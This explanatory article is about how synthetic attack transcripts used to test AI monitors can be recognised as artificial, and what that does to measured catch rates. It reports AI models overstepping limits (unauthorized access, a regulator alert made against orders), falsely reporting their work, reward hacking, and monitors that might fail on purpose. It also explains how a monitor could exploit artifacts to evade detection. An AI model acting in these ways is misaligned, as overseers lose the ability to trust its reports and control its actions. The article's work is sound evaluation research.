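# Generator artifacts: how AI-written attack examples can be recognized as synthetic

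## Why monitors are tested on synthetic attacks, and what recognition would spoil

A generator artifact is a feature of an artificial example that comes from how the example was made rather than from what it depicts. In AI safety, these artifacts matter mainly for monitors. Companies now let AI models work as agents, which carry out tasks by running commands, editing files and reading the results with little supervision. A monitor is another model that reads the record of such a session and scores how suspicious it looks, so that people can inspect the worst cases. To test a monitor, its developers need sessions in which the agent does something harmful. They have very few real ones, so they write them or have another model write them. If the written sessions contain generator artifacts, the monitor may react to those, which would make its scores less informative than the developers suppose.

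Suppose a software company asks a coding agent to tidy the configuration files that control who can open which storage folders. The model inside the agent is called the policy model, after the reinforcement learning term for how an agent chooses its actions. It reads the files, merges some duplicate rules, runs the tests and reports back. A red team, which attacks systems to test them, then adds a harmful change to the record of this harmless session. Among forty sensible edits, one now lets an outside account read customer records, and the closing report doesn't mention it. The person, model or pipeline of models that writes the change is the generator. The finished record of instructions, messages, tool calls and tool results is a transcript, and this one contains a synthetic attack. The attack would be genuine if the policy model had made the same edit of its own accord during real work.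 The monitor reads the transcript and returns a suspicion score, and the red team counts the attack as caught if the score passes a threshold. The monitor's miss rate, or false negative rate, is the share of attacks it fails to catch over a few hundred such transcripts.

### Why genuine attacks are too rare to test on

Monitors are tested on synthetic attacks because hardly any genuine ones exist. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that leading models rarely scheme (pursue their own aims while hiding them) unless someone induces them to.

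For its September 2026 assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts from its own red-teaming, evaluations and training environments. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts it flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity, or about one in 120 million transcripts, which is too few to build a test set of several hundred attacks. This figure is not a general rate of misbehaviour, because the search covered only one kind of harm and all four incidents happened during hacking exercises in which the model had instructions to attack something.

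A collection of genuine attacks also includes only those that somebody noticed, but the most important ones for a monitor are those that people and earlier monitors overlooked. Anthropic's first search, over about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four incidents. Staff found it later, after they came across another set of transcripts from runs with internet access.

A model that has not yet been deployed has no record of real attacks. In *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators*, Griffin, Makins and colleagues (2026) describe synthetic attacks as proxies for dangerous behaviour that no one has yet seen, and give three reasons why they may be poor proxies. First, the text may be off-policy, meaning that the policy model would almost never have written it under its ordinary instructions. Second, the session takes place in a safe test environment that may not resemble the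 real one. Third, the red team picks the harm in advance, and a real failure may not resemble anything on its list. Better generation would fix only the first problem. A monitor's miss rate on a test is therefore not its miss rate in deployment. Griffin and colleagues hold that anyone who wants to treat the test result as evidence about deployment must argue for this explicitly, and that how to make such an argument convincing is an open problem.

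### Two questions about one transcript

A monitor reading the doctored session could answer two different questions, whether the session is an attack (the attack question) and whether someone made the transcript for a test (the origin question). Developers care about the attack question and usually score only that.

Recognition spoils the test if a monitor's judgment of whether an example is synthetic affects its judgment of whether the example is an attack. Suppose a monitor flags 95 of 100 synthetic attacks, all of which carry some recognizable mark of their generator. This result measures how often the monitor flags attacks that look like tests. Attacks in real use would not look like tests, and the test includes none of that kind. The monitor might flag 95 in 100 of those too, or it might flag only 40. Adding a thousand more attacks from the same generator would make the estimate for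 marked attacks more precise, but it wouldn't help estimate the rate for unmarked ones.

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, whether or not it says so. Researchers have mostly studied it in the policy model. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), which describes a new version of a tool for automated audits of model behaviour, states the usual worry that models may act more cautiously when they notice a test than they would in deployment, so the test overestimates their safety. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK government's AI Security Institute, distinguishes two ways of measuring evaluation awareness. Unprompted awareness is how often a model raises the possibility of a test by itself, and prompted awareness is how well it can tell evaluation from deployment when asked.

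Much like a model in the prompted measurement, a monitor receives a finished transcript and must judge it. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) runs the prompted measurement on a larger scale, with 413 evaluation and 333 deployment transcripts. A judge model reads each transcript and is then asked whether it comes from evaluation or deployment. A high score would show that a model can identify a transcript's origin when asked, but not whether a monitor would consider the origin unprompted and let it change its suspicion score.

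Direct evidence on this point is thin, and the cleanest experiment tests a related effect. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) had three judge models label 1,520 fixed responses as safe or unsafe. They varied one sentence in the judge's instructions, which said that the scores would lead to the retraining of the model that wrote the responses, its permanent shutdown, or its release to millions of users. In the largest shift, one judge's rate of calling subtly harmful responses unsafe fell from 33.1% to 23.3%. A keyword search of that judge's written reasoning found no acknowledgement of the added sentence in any of 4,560 judgements. Most shifts were smaller, a few were towards strictness, and the headline count of 58 lenient results out of 72 includes some with no shift. The added sentence also did not concern where the responses came from. Still, the experiment supports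 the view that a judge's verdict can change while the content stays the same, and that reading the judge's reasoning may not reveal this.

Anthropic tested new offline monitors on the session from one of its incidents and found that they would have missed the incident. The policy model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated and conclude that no real harm was taking place. This is a single case, and the false impression came from the policy model rather than a generator, but a monitor that recognizes an attack example as synthetic could likewise judge it harmless because it isn't real.

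Artifacts can raise or lower a monitor's measured performance. Griffin and colleagues found that words from a generator's instructions leak into the transcript, and that monitors then quote those words as grounds for suspicion. The monitor catches the test attack partly because of a clue that a real attack might not contain. In other cases, similar leaks made monitors more lenient. The agent seemed to be following an instruction that the monitor could not see, or to have hallucinated one, so the monitor judged the harmful act to be an honest mistake. Griffin and colleagues do not claim to know the size or direction of the net effect.

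This matters most when developers cannot trust the monitor, because a monitor with its own aims might have reason to do its job well only when it thinks a transcript is a test.

If every attack in a collection is synthetic and every harmless session is real, no score computed on that collection can show whether a monitor is detecting attacks or synthetic text. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) guards against this problem when it asks a judge to pick the more realistic of two transcripts. Of its 30 real comparison sessions, 10 contain misaligned behaviour, "so that misbehaviour is not itself a tell". Ten sessions are few, but without them the judge could have scored well by treating all bad behaviour as staged.

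### Deliberate and innocent failure

A monitor might recognize from an artifact that an attack is synthetic, conclude that it is being tested, and deliberately behave differently. This strategic use of evaluation awareness requires a monitor that both notices the artifact and has some motive to act on it.

The innocent case requires neither. Developers often train or tune monitors on synthetic attacks, for the same reason they test on them. If all the attacks in the training data share an artifact that the harmless sessions lack, the artifact predicts the label, and training rewards the monitor for relying on it, even though no one intended this and the monitor is not hiding anything. In the running example, the monitor might learn that sessions whose last edit is followed by an unusually tidy summary are bad. It would then miss a genuine attack with an untidy summary and raise false alarms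 over harmless work with a tidy one.

*Believe It or Not* (2025) studies false facts that researchers implant in a model by further training, and raises both possibilities in that setting. A probe (a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations) may distinguish implanted facts from others by detecting features of synthetic data instead of signs that the model believes the facts. A highly intelligent model might also notice that a fact is associated with such features and come to doubt it.

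There is a fair amount of evidence for the innocent case, mostly from probes for deception. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes trained only on neutral, contrasting examples learn "distributional shortcuts" that trivial changes of style can break. Adding as few as four stylistic variants to the training data made the probes work on styles they had not been trained on. Even then, the probes detected that the model had deceptive instructions, not that it had followed them. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) is closer to the contrast between genuine and synthetic attacks, because it compares lies that a model tells on instruction with lies that it tells spontaneously. Probes trained on spontaneous lies detected instructed ones almost perfectly. Transfer in the other direction was worse, and probes that had to name the type of deception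 did no better than chance. The worse transfer is a problem because instructed examples are the ones developers can make in quantity.

In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) report the same weakness. When their lie detector was trained on one data set and used on another, the share of truthful responses it flagged as lies could rise to impractical levels.

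The evidence on monitors that read transcripts is more mixed. Storf and colleagues tuned monitors on 2,000 transcripts, half of them harmless, from two synthetic pipelines, and tested them on 7,500 others in which agents had worked in real software environments. Choosing the best combination from 15 candidate prompts and three models gave scores of 0.853 and 0.866, on a measure where a perfect monitor gets 1 and a random one 0.1, so the synthetic data did contain useful information about attacks. Heavier tuning improved the scores little and seemed, on inspection, to exploit quirks of the synthetic data. But artifacts may not explain the whole plateau, since a monitor tuned on 1,000 transcripts from the test environments themselves reached only 0.81. The test attacks were also synthetic, because the agents had received hidden instructions to misbehave, so the test would not have revealed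 any shortcut common to both sets of transcripts.

The artifacts that could contribute to either failure fall into four kinds. The first is difficulty, since the red team's change may be far more blatant or far subtler than anything the policy model would attempt. The second is uniformity, as when three hundred attacks from one generator all open the same sort of access in the same part of the file. The third is authorship, since the inserted code and messages may not read like the policy model's own, so the session seems to switch authors halfway through. The fourth is traces of the production process, such as a phrase left over from the generator's instructions or a tool result that no real tool would return.

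### Suspicion from the task and suspicion from the environment

Even a better generator could not remove everything that makes a transcript look like a test. Souly and colleagues distinguish evaluation awareness caused by the task from awareness caused by the simulated environment. The task is what the model has to do and what is at stake, while the environment is everything around it, above all the user's messages and the tools' responses. Anthropic adopted this distinction for its audits. It counts unusual authority, access to sensitive information and contradictory goals as part of the task, and implausible users, tool responses that contradict one another and obviously planted temptations as part of the environment.

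The task itself may unavoidably make a model suspect a test. Many of the worst harms can occur only in high-stakes work that companies do not yet give to models, so a well-informed model has good reason to doubt that such a situation is real. Models could hardly distinguish ordinary tasks run in the Institute's simulated environment from real sessions, but they still recognized its sabotage scenarios as tests, often mentioning the high stakes. Souly and colleagues argue that if the same tasks come up in deployment, they will arouse the same suspicion there, so the test remains a reasonable guide.

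The argument also applies to monitors, and the rarity of genuine attacks strengthens it. A monitor with information about how rarely real agents attack and how often developers stage attacks could infer from the outside account's new access alone that it was probably looking at a test. Making the transcript more realistic would not prevent this. But a genuine attack would prompt the same inference just as strongly, so a monitor that became lenient for this reason would also be lenient in the test, and its measured miss rate would include the resulting misses. The test becomes misleading when it contains cues that are absent in use, such as an oddly worded tool result.

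This holds only to the extent that the staged attacks resemble those that would occur in real use. If a policy model's real failures would be small and careless, a red team that writes only spectacular sabotage makes the test differ from real use through the task itself. Avoidable cues are also hard to separate in practice from the features a scenario needs. Anthropic built a classifier to remove the cues while keeping those features, and found that it sometimes intervened too much and sometimes too little. Of the four kinds of artifact, difficulty is the hardest to classify this way, because how much harm the agent can do is part of the task, but an opportunity that is too convenient is a flaw in the simulation.

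## Measuring how far synthetic and genuine attacks can be told apart

The total variation distance, D, measures how much two probability distributions differ, and it limits how misleading a monitor's test can be. Here, one distribution gives the probability of each possible transcript when a particular generator writes the attacks, and the other gives its probability when the policy model attacks of its own accord. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) defines D as the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. An event is any property that a transcript either has or lacks, such as a bulleted list in its closing summary. If 70% of synthetic attacks and 20% of genuine ones have such a list, D is at least 0.5. D is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if no transcript could come from both.

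### What the distance guarantees

"The monitor flags this transcript" is also an event. Its probability under the first distribution is the monitor's catch rate on synthetic attacks, and its probability under the second is the catch rate on genuine ones. By definition the two cannot differ by more than D, so

catch rate on genuine attacks ≥ catch rate on synthetic attacks − D.

This bound holds however the monitor works and whether or not it fails deliberately. It also holds in the other direction, so the monitor can do better on genuine attacks than on synthetic ones by at most D.

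D measures every difference between synthetic and genuine attacks that is present in the monitor's input, including differences that are not artifacts, such as a red team's preference for worse harms. If the developers strip the timestamps from all transcripts before passing them to the monitor, an implausible timestamp no longer contributes to D. Processing of this kind cannot increase D.

The same reasoning limits any classifier that tries to answer the origin question. The share of synthetic attacks that it flags as synthetic can exceed the share of genuine attacks that it wrongly flags by at most D. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, turned this into a limit on the AUROC, the probability that a classifier gives a random synthetic example a higher score than a random genuine one:

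AUROC ≤ 1/2 + D − D²/2.

The formula comes from plotting the share of synthetic attacks flagged against the share of genuine attacks flagged, for every possible threshold. The curve cannot rise above a line that starts at height D and climbs at 45 degrees until it reaches 1, and the area under that line is the right-hand side of the formula. Even for the best classifier, the area under the curve cannot exceed 0.68 when D is 0.2, or 0.875 when D is 0.5. Sadasivan and colleagues studied how to tell machine-written text from human text, but their theorem holds for any two distributions. The best classifier reaches the bound for only some pairs of distributions.

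### What a trained classifier can show

Nobody can calculate D for real transcripts, because that would require knowing the probability of every possible transcript under both distributions. Sadasivan and colleagues say that estimating the distance from a finite sample is extremely challenging even for ordinary text. They computed it exactly only for a toy language with three-token sequences. For real text, they sorted the vocabulary into five groups and compared sequences of groups, which discards most of what might distinguish two authors.

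A classifier two-sample test is more practical. The developers collect synthetic and genuine attacks, train a classifier on part of the collection to tell them apart, and test it on the rest, since it could separate the training examples by memorizing them. If it flags a larger share of the synthetic attacks than of the genuine ones, by more than chance would explain, the distributions differ. The gap between the two shares estimates a lower bound on D.

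The test cannot show that D is small. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) uses Le Cam's lemma, a classical result that a classifier's two error rates must add up to at least 1 − D. Only an ideal classifier, built from the exact probabilities, is certain to reach this minimum. A real classifier may do worse because it is too simple, has too few examples or uses the wrong features. Even if it performs no better than chance, a more capable monitor might still tell the synthetic attacks from genuine ones.

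Suppose the company's coding-agent monitor catches 95% of synthetic attacks. Suppose the company also has plenty of genuine attacks, and a classifier labels 40% of the synthetic attacks and 10% of the genuine ones as synthetic. Then D is at least 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30, so the guaranteed catch rate on genuine attacks is at most 95% − 30% = 65%. If a better classifier later raised the lower bound on D to 0.60, the guarantee would fall to at most 35%, even though the monitor and the attacks were the same.

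The monitor may still catch 95% of genuine attacks, because it may not depend on whatever the classifier detected. Even if the monitor used the classifier's verdict to do as badly as possible on genuine attacks, that information alone could not bring its catch rate down near 65%. To keep its 95% on the test, it would have to catch at least 55 of every 60 unflagged synthetic attacks, even if it caught all the flagged ones. If it caught flagged and unflagged genuine attacks at those same rates, it would catch 92.5% of genuine attacks overall. Its catch rate could fall to 65% only if it used something the classifier had missed, for example by letting through every attack with a feature found in 30% of genuine attacks and no synthetic ones.

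### Base rates

To fail only on genuine attacks, a monitor has to judge whether each attack is genuine. That judgment depends on both the artifact and how common each kind of attack is. Suppose the monitor sees 10,000 attacks, of which 9,900 are synthetic and 100 are genuine. The table compares the weak artifact from the example, which appears in 40% of synthetic and 10% of genuine attacks, with a strong one that appears in 99.9% of synthetic and 0.1% of genuine attacks.

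| Artifact | Synthetic attacks without it (of 9,900) | Genuine attacks without it (of 100) | Chance that an attack without it is genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 5,940 | 90 | 1.5% |
| Strong | about 10 | about 100 | 91% |

An attack that lacks the weak artifact is still almost certainly synthetic. A monitor that let all such attacks through would fail 60% of its tests, and its developers would notice. With the strong artifact, a monitor that let through attacks without it could miss nearly every genuine attack and fail only about ten tests in 9,900, for a measured catch rate of 99.9%.

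With 99 synthetic attacks per genuine one, an attack without an artifact is more likely genuine than synthetic only if genuine attacks lack that artifact more than 99 times as often as synthetic ones do. Developers can raise this threshold by mixing more synthetic attacks into what the monitor sees. With 9,999 synthetic attacks per genuine one, an attack without the strong artifact would again be about 91% likely to be synthetic.

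A rare feature of genuine attacks can also identify them. If 5% of genuine attacks and one in 10,000 synthetic ones contain a particular error message, an attack that contains it is about 83% likely to be genuine. This feature adds very little to D, which is appropriate because a monitor that relied on it would lose only 5 percentage points of its catch rate. But if the attacks with that message were the most harmful ones, the small average loss would be misleading.

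Base rates don't protect against innocent failure, because a monitor that learned to rely on an artifact in training does so without estimating how likely it is that it's being tested.

### Many transcripts at once

Small differences add up when a reader knows that a whole batch of transcripts has the same origin. Suppose someone receives 100 attacks that are either all synthetic or all genuine, and looks for the weak artifact from the example. About 40 of them will have it if they are synthetic, and about 10 if they are genuine, so a reader who draws the line at 25 will rarely be wrong. Chakraborty and colleagues prove the general result for n independent samples:

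D for the whole batch ≥ 1 − 2·exp(−nD²/2).

If D is 0.30 for a single transcript, the distance between batches of 100 transcripts is at least 0.97. If D is 0.10, batches of about 600 are enough for a distance of 0.90. Samples that depend on one another carry less information, and Chakraborty and colleagues show that the stronger the dependence, the more samples are needed. In their tests on human-written and machine-written news and encyclopaedia passages, the AUROC of a simple classifier based on word counts rose from 0.73 to 0.97 when it received two passages of the same origin instead of one.

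A set of attacks can therefore be recognizable as synthetic even if the red team finds each one plausible when read on its own. If three hundred of them make the same kind of change, a reader can notice the repetition without knowing the generator's habits.

A monitor that reads one transcript at a time and keeps no memory between them cannot detect repetition across transcripts, so the D of a single transcript still limits its error. A monitor that reviews many sessions together, keeps notes or trains on the whole set can detect the repetition.

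### Suspicion, questions and comparisons

Researchers rarely have samples of both synthetic and genuine attacks to compare, so they mostly measure evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested. They either count how often the model remarks on this unprompted or ask it to tell tests from deployment. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) treats the count of unprompted remarks as a lower bound, because a model can suspect a test without saying so, and the ability to tell the two apart when asked as closer to an upper bound.

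The count also depends on how much of a model's reasoning its provider reveals. In Ahlqvist and colleagues' transcripts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 always showed readable reasoning, Claude Opus 4.8 showed only summaries, and GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash sometimes showed neither, so a low count for either of those two may reflect missing text. The count may not be zero even for real sessions. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* reports a scan for such remarks that returned "unsure" for 5 of 900 simulated sessions and flagged 1 of 100 real ones.

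The 12 judge models in *EvalDetectBench* reached AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.89 when asked about finished transcripts. By the formula above, the lowest score implies a distance of at least about 0.31 between the benchmark's evaluation and deployment transcripts, and the highest implies at least 0.53. Both collections are mixed, though, so this distance doesn't measure how far apart two kinds of attack are.

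The wording of the question can greatly change a judge's answers. On two of the benchmarks, GPT-5.4 classified almost no transcripts as evaluations when asked about the motive behind the interaction, but nearly all of them when asked about its origin. Questions chosen for one model did not work well for others, and using a fixed set lowered the AUROC by up to 0.08. *EvalDetectBench* therefore chooses up to five questions for each judge from a list of 20.

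A judge's scores also depend on which model wrote the deployment transcripts, so a judge that seems to recognize tests can partly be recognizing the author. When six models judged one another's real sessions, which model produced a session explained 11.25% of the variation in scores. All the judges rated sessions by Claude models as more like deployment than sessions by GPT or Gemini models. The effect remained even when the judge rewrote up to the last nine messages.

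Asking a model whether a session is a test may itself suggest that it is one. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it stays the same if the question raises all scores equally, but changes if the question makes ambiguous real sessions score higher than obvious tests. *EvalDetectBench* also assumes, without testing it, that the judges answer honestly. This assumption matters most for monitors that might fail on purpose.

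A trained classifier avoids both problems because it doesn't have to be questioned and has no motives. But it needs labelled examples of both kinds, and it will use any difference between the two collections, even differences in length, date or subject that have nothing to do with how a test differs from real use.

### The realism win rate

Pairwise comparison is meant to avoid the poor calibration of single ratings. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) pair a test transcript with every real transcript in a reference set. For each pair, they tell a judge model that one transcript is a test and ask it to rank the two by realism. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge ranks the test as more realistic. If the judge cannot tell them apart, the rate should be near 50%.

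Kissane and colleagues found single ratings unsatisfactory. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated transcripts from 0 to 10, its scores clustered at a few values, and it sometimes confidently called real coding sessions tests. The win rate varied more smoothly. All their measures showed the same methods making audits more realistic, so the win rate is probably a reasonable guide to whether one version of a test is better than another.

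The absolute value of the win rate is harder to interpret. If each pair appears equally often in both orders, a win rate of w implies that D is at least 1 − √(2w), because the judge's share of correct answers, 1 − w, cannot exceed the AUROC ceiling. A win rate of 10% shows that D is at least 0.55. A win rate of 45% shows only that D is at least 0.05, so D could still be 0.9 if the judge is poor. Like a trained classifier, the comparison can reveal a difference, but failing to find one does not show that none exists.

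The order in which a judge sees the two transcripts affects the result. In a test in March and April 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 compared ten simulated audits, five about resistance to shutdown and five about scheming, with ten real conversations about technical work. Each judge saw every pair three times in each order. Both found the audits more realistic when they came second, by 30 to 43 percentage points for Sonnet 4.5 and 7 to 9 for Opus 4.5. In one case, Sonnet 4.5 classified a transcript as a constructed evaluation when it came first and as genuine research work when it came second.

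Sonnet 4.5 showed the same preference on audits built from real code and system prompts. In a pilot with Opus 4.5, these audits won none of the 50 comparisons, even in the favoured second position, so the pilot could not measure an order effect.

The same judges also rated each transcript alone, from 0 to 10, three times. No audit had a higher average score than any real conversation, which implies a win rate of 0%. In direct comparisons, averaged over both orders, the audits won 28% to 45% of the time with Sonnet 4.5 and 4.4% to 7% with Opus 4.5. Some disagreement between the two methods is expected, because averaging three ratings removes noise that a single comparison contains, but this noise seems unlikely to explain a win rate of 45%.

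Part of the explanation may be the order effect. A judge that always picked the second transcript would give every test, however crude, a win rate of exactly 50% once the orders were balanced, and a weaker preference for the second position also pulls the rate towards 50%. Balancing the orders is still necessary, since otherwise the rate depends on an arbitrary choice, but it doesn't remove this inflation. Reporting the rate for each order separately would at least expose it. The experiment used only two judges from one company, two kinds of scenario and ten real conversations, so the size of the effect may well differ elsewhere. It also doesn't settle whether rating transcripts alone or in pairs better represents the recognition that matters, though rating them alone is closer to the situation of a monitor that reads one session at a time.

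Studies also use different judges, so their win rates are not comparable. Ahlqvist and colleagues use the audited model itself as the judge. On audits without their improvements, the win rate was 66% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 12% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 3% for Claude Opus 4.7. The transcripts also differed, since each model judged audits it had taken part in, but Kissane and colleagues found in a small check that changing the judge had a large effect and changing the audited model had hardly any. A high win rate with a weak judge is therefore little evidence that a strong monitor would fail to recognize the transcripts as synthetic. Ahlqvist and colleagues acknowledge that they did not validate the models' judgments against human ones.

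Finally, the right benchmark is sometimes the win rate of genuine transcripts rather than 50%. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, a model continued real coding sessions, and a judge compared the results with other real sessions. The untouched originals won 43% of their comparisons and the continuations 42%. The continuations were an estimated 1.2 points worse, with a confidence interval from 4.0 points worse to 1.5 points better. Cutting the transcripts to equal length made little difference, so length did not decide the comparison. This is good evidence that the continuations lost little realism to that judge. However, the 90 continuations came from only ten sessions, and differences between those sessions accounted for 92% of the variation in win rate. The judge was also the same model that had written the simulated user messages and tool results.

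### The missing reference sample

Measuring how far synthetic attacks differ from genuine ones would require comparing the two, but most studies compare tests with harmless real use. Souly and colleagues took their deployment data from the UK AI Security Institute's own use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Kissane and colleagues used 25 Claude Code sessions from one researcher. Ahlqvist and colleagues used 20 Claude Code sessions from safety researchers and 20 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

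The distance between synthetic attacks and harmless sessions is almost useless for estimating the distance between synthetic and genuine attacks, which is the one that matters for a monitor. A classifier may separate synthetic attacks from harmless sessions perfectly just by detecting attacks. The first distance would then be 1, while the second could be 0.

Kissane and colleagues have direct evidence that judges mistake harmful content for a sign that a transcript is a test. They assembled a second reference set from ten coding sessions, ten WildChat conversations in which users made harmful requests, and ten in which the user was in an unusual or vulnerable situation. When Sonnet 4.5 compared these real transcripts with one another, it tended to pick the harmful conversations as the tests. Gemini 3 Pro did this less. If Sonnet 4.5 reacts the same way to an agent's misbehaviour, it would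 also label many genuine attacks as tests, and a low win rate for synthetic attacks would partly measure its tendency to label harmful transcripts as tests. Even this reference set contains no attacks by a model, because the harm in it comes from the users.

A few designs get closer. In one experiment, Ahlqvist and colleagues gave the auditor (the model that plays the user and the environment) the first message of a real coding session and compared the resulting simulation with the original. Both transcripts concern the same task, so the difference between them comes from the simulation. The comparison can reveal a badly simulated tool or an unnatural user, but not how a red team writes an attack, because the tasks are harmless.

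Other designs add real misbehaviour to the reference set. Of the ten misaligned sessions in the continuation study, four were high severity, five medium and one low. The deployment transcripts in *EvalDetectBench* include sessions in which agents took unauthorized actions, went beyond their task or deleted data. These are probably the closest to genuine attacks in any public reference set. But they are a small part of it, and both studies measured how well a judge recognizes tests in general, with no separate results for cases where both transcripts contain harm.

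Even a developer who set out to collect genuine attacks would struggle to collect enough for a precise estimate. If a classifier flags 2 of 20 genuine attacks as synthetic, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 1% to 32%. If it also flags 40% of synthetic attacks, the gap between the two rates could be as small as 8 points. With 10 of 100 genuine attacks flagged, the interval would still run from about 5% to 18%. Anthropic's search found four incidents, and if the classifier flagged none of four genuine attacks, the true rate could be as high as 60%.

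## Attacks that are too obvious or of the wrong difficulty

Synthetic attacks of the wrong difficulty can distort a monitor's test result even if the monitor never identifies a transcript as synthetic. The monitor looks better than it is if the attacks are easier to spot than genuine ones would be, and worse if they are harder. Both happen, but the usual steps of building a test set mostly lead generators to produce attacks that are too easy.

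### How generators drift towards blatant attacks

Attacks become too obvious partly because a red team that wants a particular harm has to name it in the instruction, and usually has to set up a situation in which the harm can happen within one session. Kissane and colleagues did both in their audits for reward hacking, in which a coding agent makes a failing test pass by cheating instead of fixing the code. Their seed instructions (the short scenario descriptions the auditor works from) named the behaviour in the first sentence. The auditor had to include a test that no correct code could pass, have the user ask the agent to leave the tests alone, and stop once the agent had cheated. A real user might never ask the agent to leave the tests alone, and then it would be much less clear whether an agent that edited the test had done anything wrong.

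Next, someone has to confirm that the result is an attack, because if a harmless session is mislabeled as one, the test will count a miss when the monitor correctly passes it. But blatant attacks are the easiest to confirm. Kissane and colleagues told their grading model to flag only clear-cut cases of reward hacking and to ignore any in which the user had applied pressure, softened the rule or said something ambiguous. That suited their purpose, which was to count how often the agent cheated entirely on its own initiative. If the same rule were used to filter a monitor's test set, it would remove many of the cases that a monitor would also find hard to judge.

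Retries add to the effect. *BugPilot* (Sonwane, White and colleagues, 2025) had a coding agent put bugs into real software, and kept a bug only if it made at least one existing test fail. If all the tests still passed, the agent had to keep changing the code until one failed. This excluded bugs that no existing test detects, which in practice are the ones most likely to reach users.

To see how much a filter can matter, suppose a red team has a generator write 1,000 versions of the attack that opens a storage folder to an outside account. The harm is obvious in 300, moderately clear in 400 and subtle in 300. A grader confirms all the obvious attacks, three quarters of the moderate ones and a fifth of the subtle ones, and the red team discards the rest.

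| Attacks | Written | Monitor's catch rate | Kept after grading | Caught among those kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 300 | 95% | 300 | 285 |
| Moderate | 400 | 80% | 300 | 240 |
| Subtle | 300 | 30% | 60 | 18 |
| All | 1,000 | 69.5% | 660 | 543 (82.3%) |

The filter cuts the share of subtle attacks from 30% to 9% and raises the measured catch rate by almost 13 points, though the monitor hasn't changed. The example also assumes that the 60 subtle attacks that survive the filter are no easier to catch than the 240 it removed. If the grader and the monitor are similar models reading the same transcripts, the attacks the grader accepted are probably the ones the monitor would catch most easily, and the filter would inflate the catch rate even more.

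Developers can limit the damage by reporting how many attacks they discarded. In this example, the catch rate on all 1,000 attacks would be at least 54.3%, even if the monitor missed all 340 discards. Developers can also run the monitor on the discards, although some will be failed attempts that the grader was right to reject. A better grader would check the effect of an attack instead of reading about it. A script that logs in as the outside account and tries to open the customer records will confirm a subtle change as readily as an obvious one. Where judgment is unavoidable, a grader can label borderline cases instead of dropping them. The judges in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* mark such verdicts as tough calls so researchers can analyse them separately.

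### What changed when audits became less blatant

Ahlqvist and colleagues provide the best evidence of what blatant scenarios leave out. Their auditor revised each of its actions to be more realistic, using feedback from a copy of the target (the model under audit). They compared these audits with unrevised ones built from the same seed instructions. For the three targets analyzed in detail, revision had similar effects on the auditor's contributions. The harm became less overt and built up more gradually, the scenario gained detail, and simulated users showed less harmful intent and put less pressure on the target to act. The audits also became longer. The share that reached the 30-turn limit rose from 18% to 72% for GPT-5.5, from 6% to 46% for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 9% to 38% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

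A general score for concerning behaviour rose for three of the targets, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and fell for GPT-5.5. The score for Gemini 3.5 Flash changed least.

Sonnet 4.6 went along with harmful requests more often in the revised audits than in the unrevised ones. The number of its transcripts scoring at least 5 out of 10 for this kind of behaviour rose from 4 to 19. In the unrevised audits, the auditor typically announced the harmful purpose, and the model refused. The revised audits presented the harm as part of routine work for a plausible employer or client, and Sonnet 4.6 often carried on after noting the problem in its reasoning. In one scenario, it was the shopping assistant of an illegal drug market. It refused nine times when the system prompt stated this openly and the user bluntly asked for MDMA. When the prompt instead read like one for ordinary shop software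 and the user asked for sellers with solid reviews, it returned a ranked list and didn't object until the next turn.

For Opus 4.8, part of the increase was similar, but much of it came from false reports about its own work, such as telling a director that a notice had been emailed when the model had no email tool. The number of transcripts with a high score in this group rose from 5 to 14. The model had little opportunity to make such reports in the short, unrevised audits.

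GPT-5.5's worst behaviour in the unrevised audits was drastic action nobody had requested, and the revised audits rarely provoked it. In one unrevised audit, the model found falsified emissions figures at a power station and alerted the regulator, then did so again after a director had ordered it to stop. In the revised version, no emissions exceeded the permit, the manager was available, and nobody ordered the model to do anything. It raised a single authorized alert and left the remaining decisions to management. Ahlqvist and colleagues point out that this comparison does not show what GPT-5.5 would have done if the realistic version had reached the same crisis.

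Testing a monitor on the unrevised transcripts would therefore mean testing it on many refusals from Sonnet 4.6 and many messages to regulators from GPT-5.5, but few cases of quiet cooperation with a harmful project. A high catch rate on the messages would be poor evidence that the monitor can catch the cooperation. The experiment did not measure how well a monitor catches either, and it compared one set of simulations with another. The revised audits also strayed further from their seed instructions, but this does not seem to explain the fall in GPT-5.5's concerning score, which was almost the same in the audits that stayed close to their instructions (0.42 points) as in all of them (0.43). Overtness, pressure and length all changed together, so it is impossible to tell from this comparison which of them mattered most.

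### Harm that looks staged when it is real

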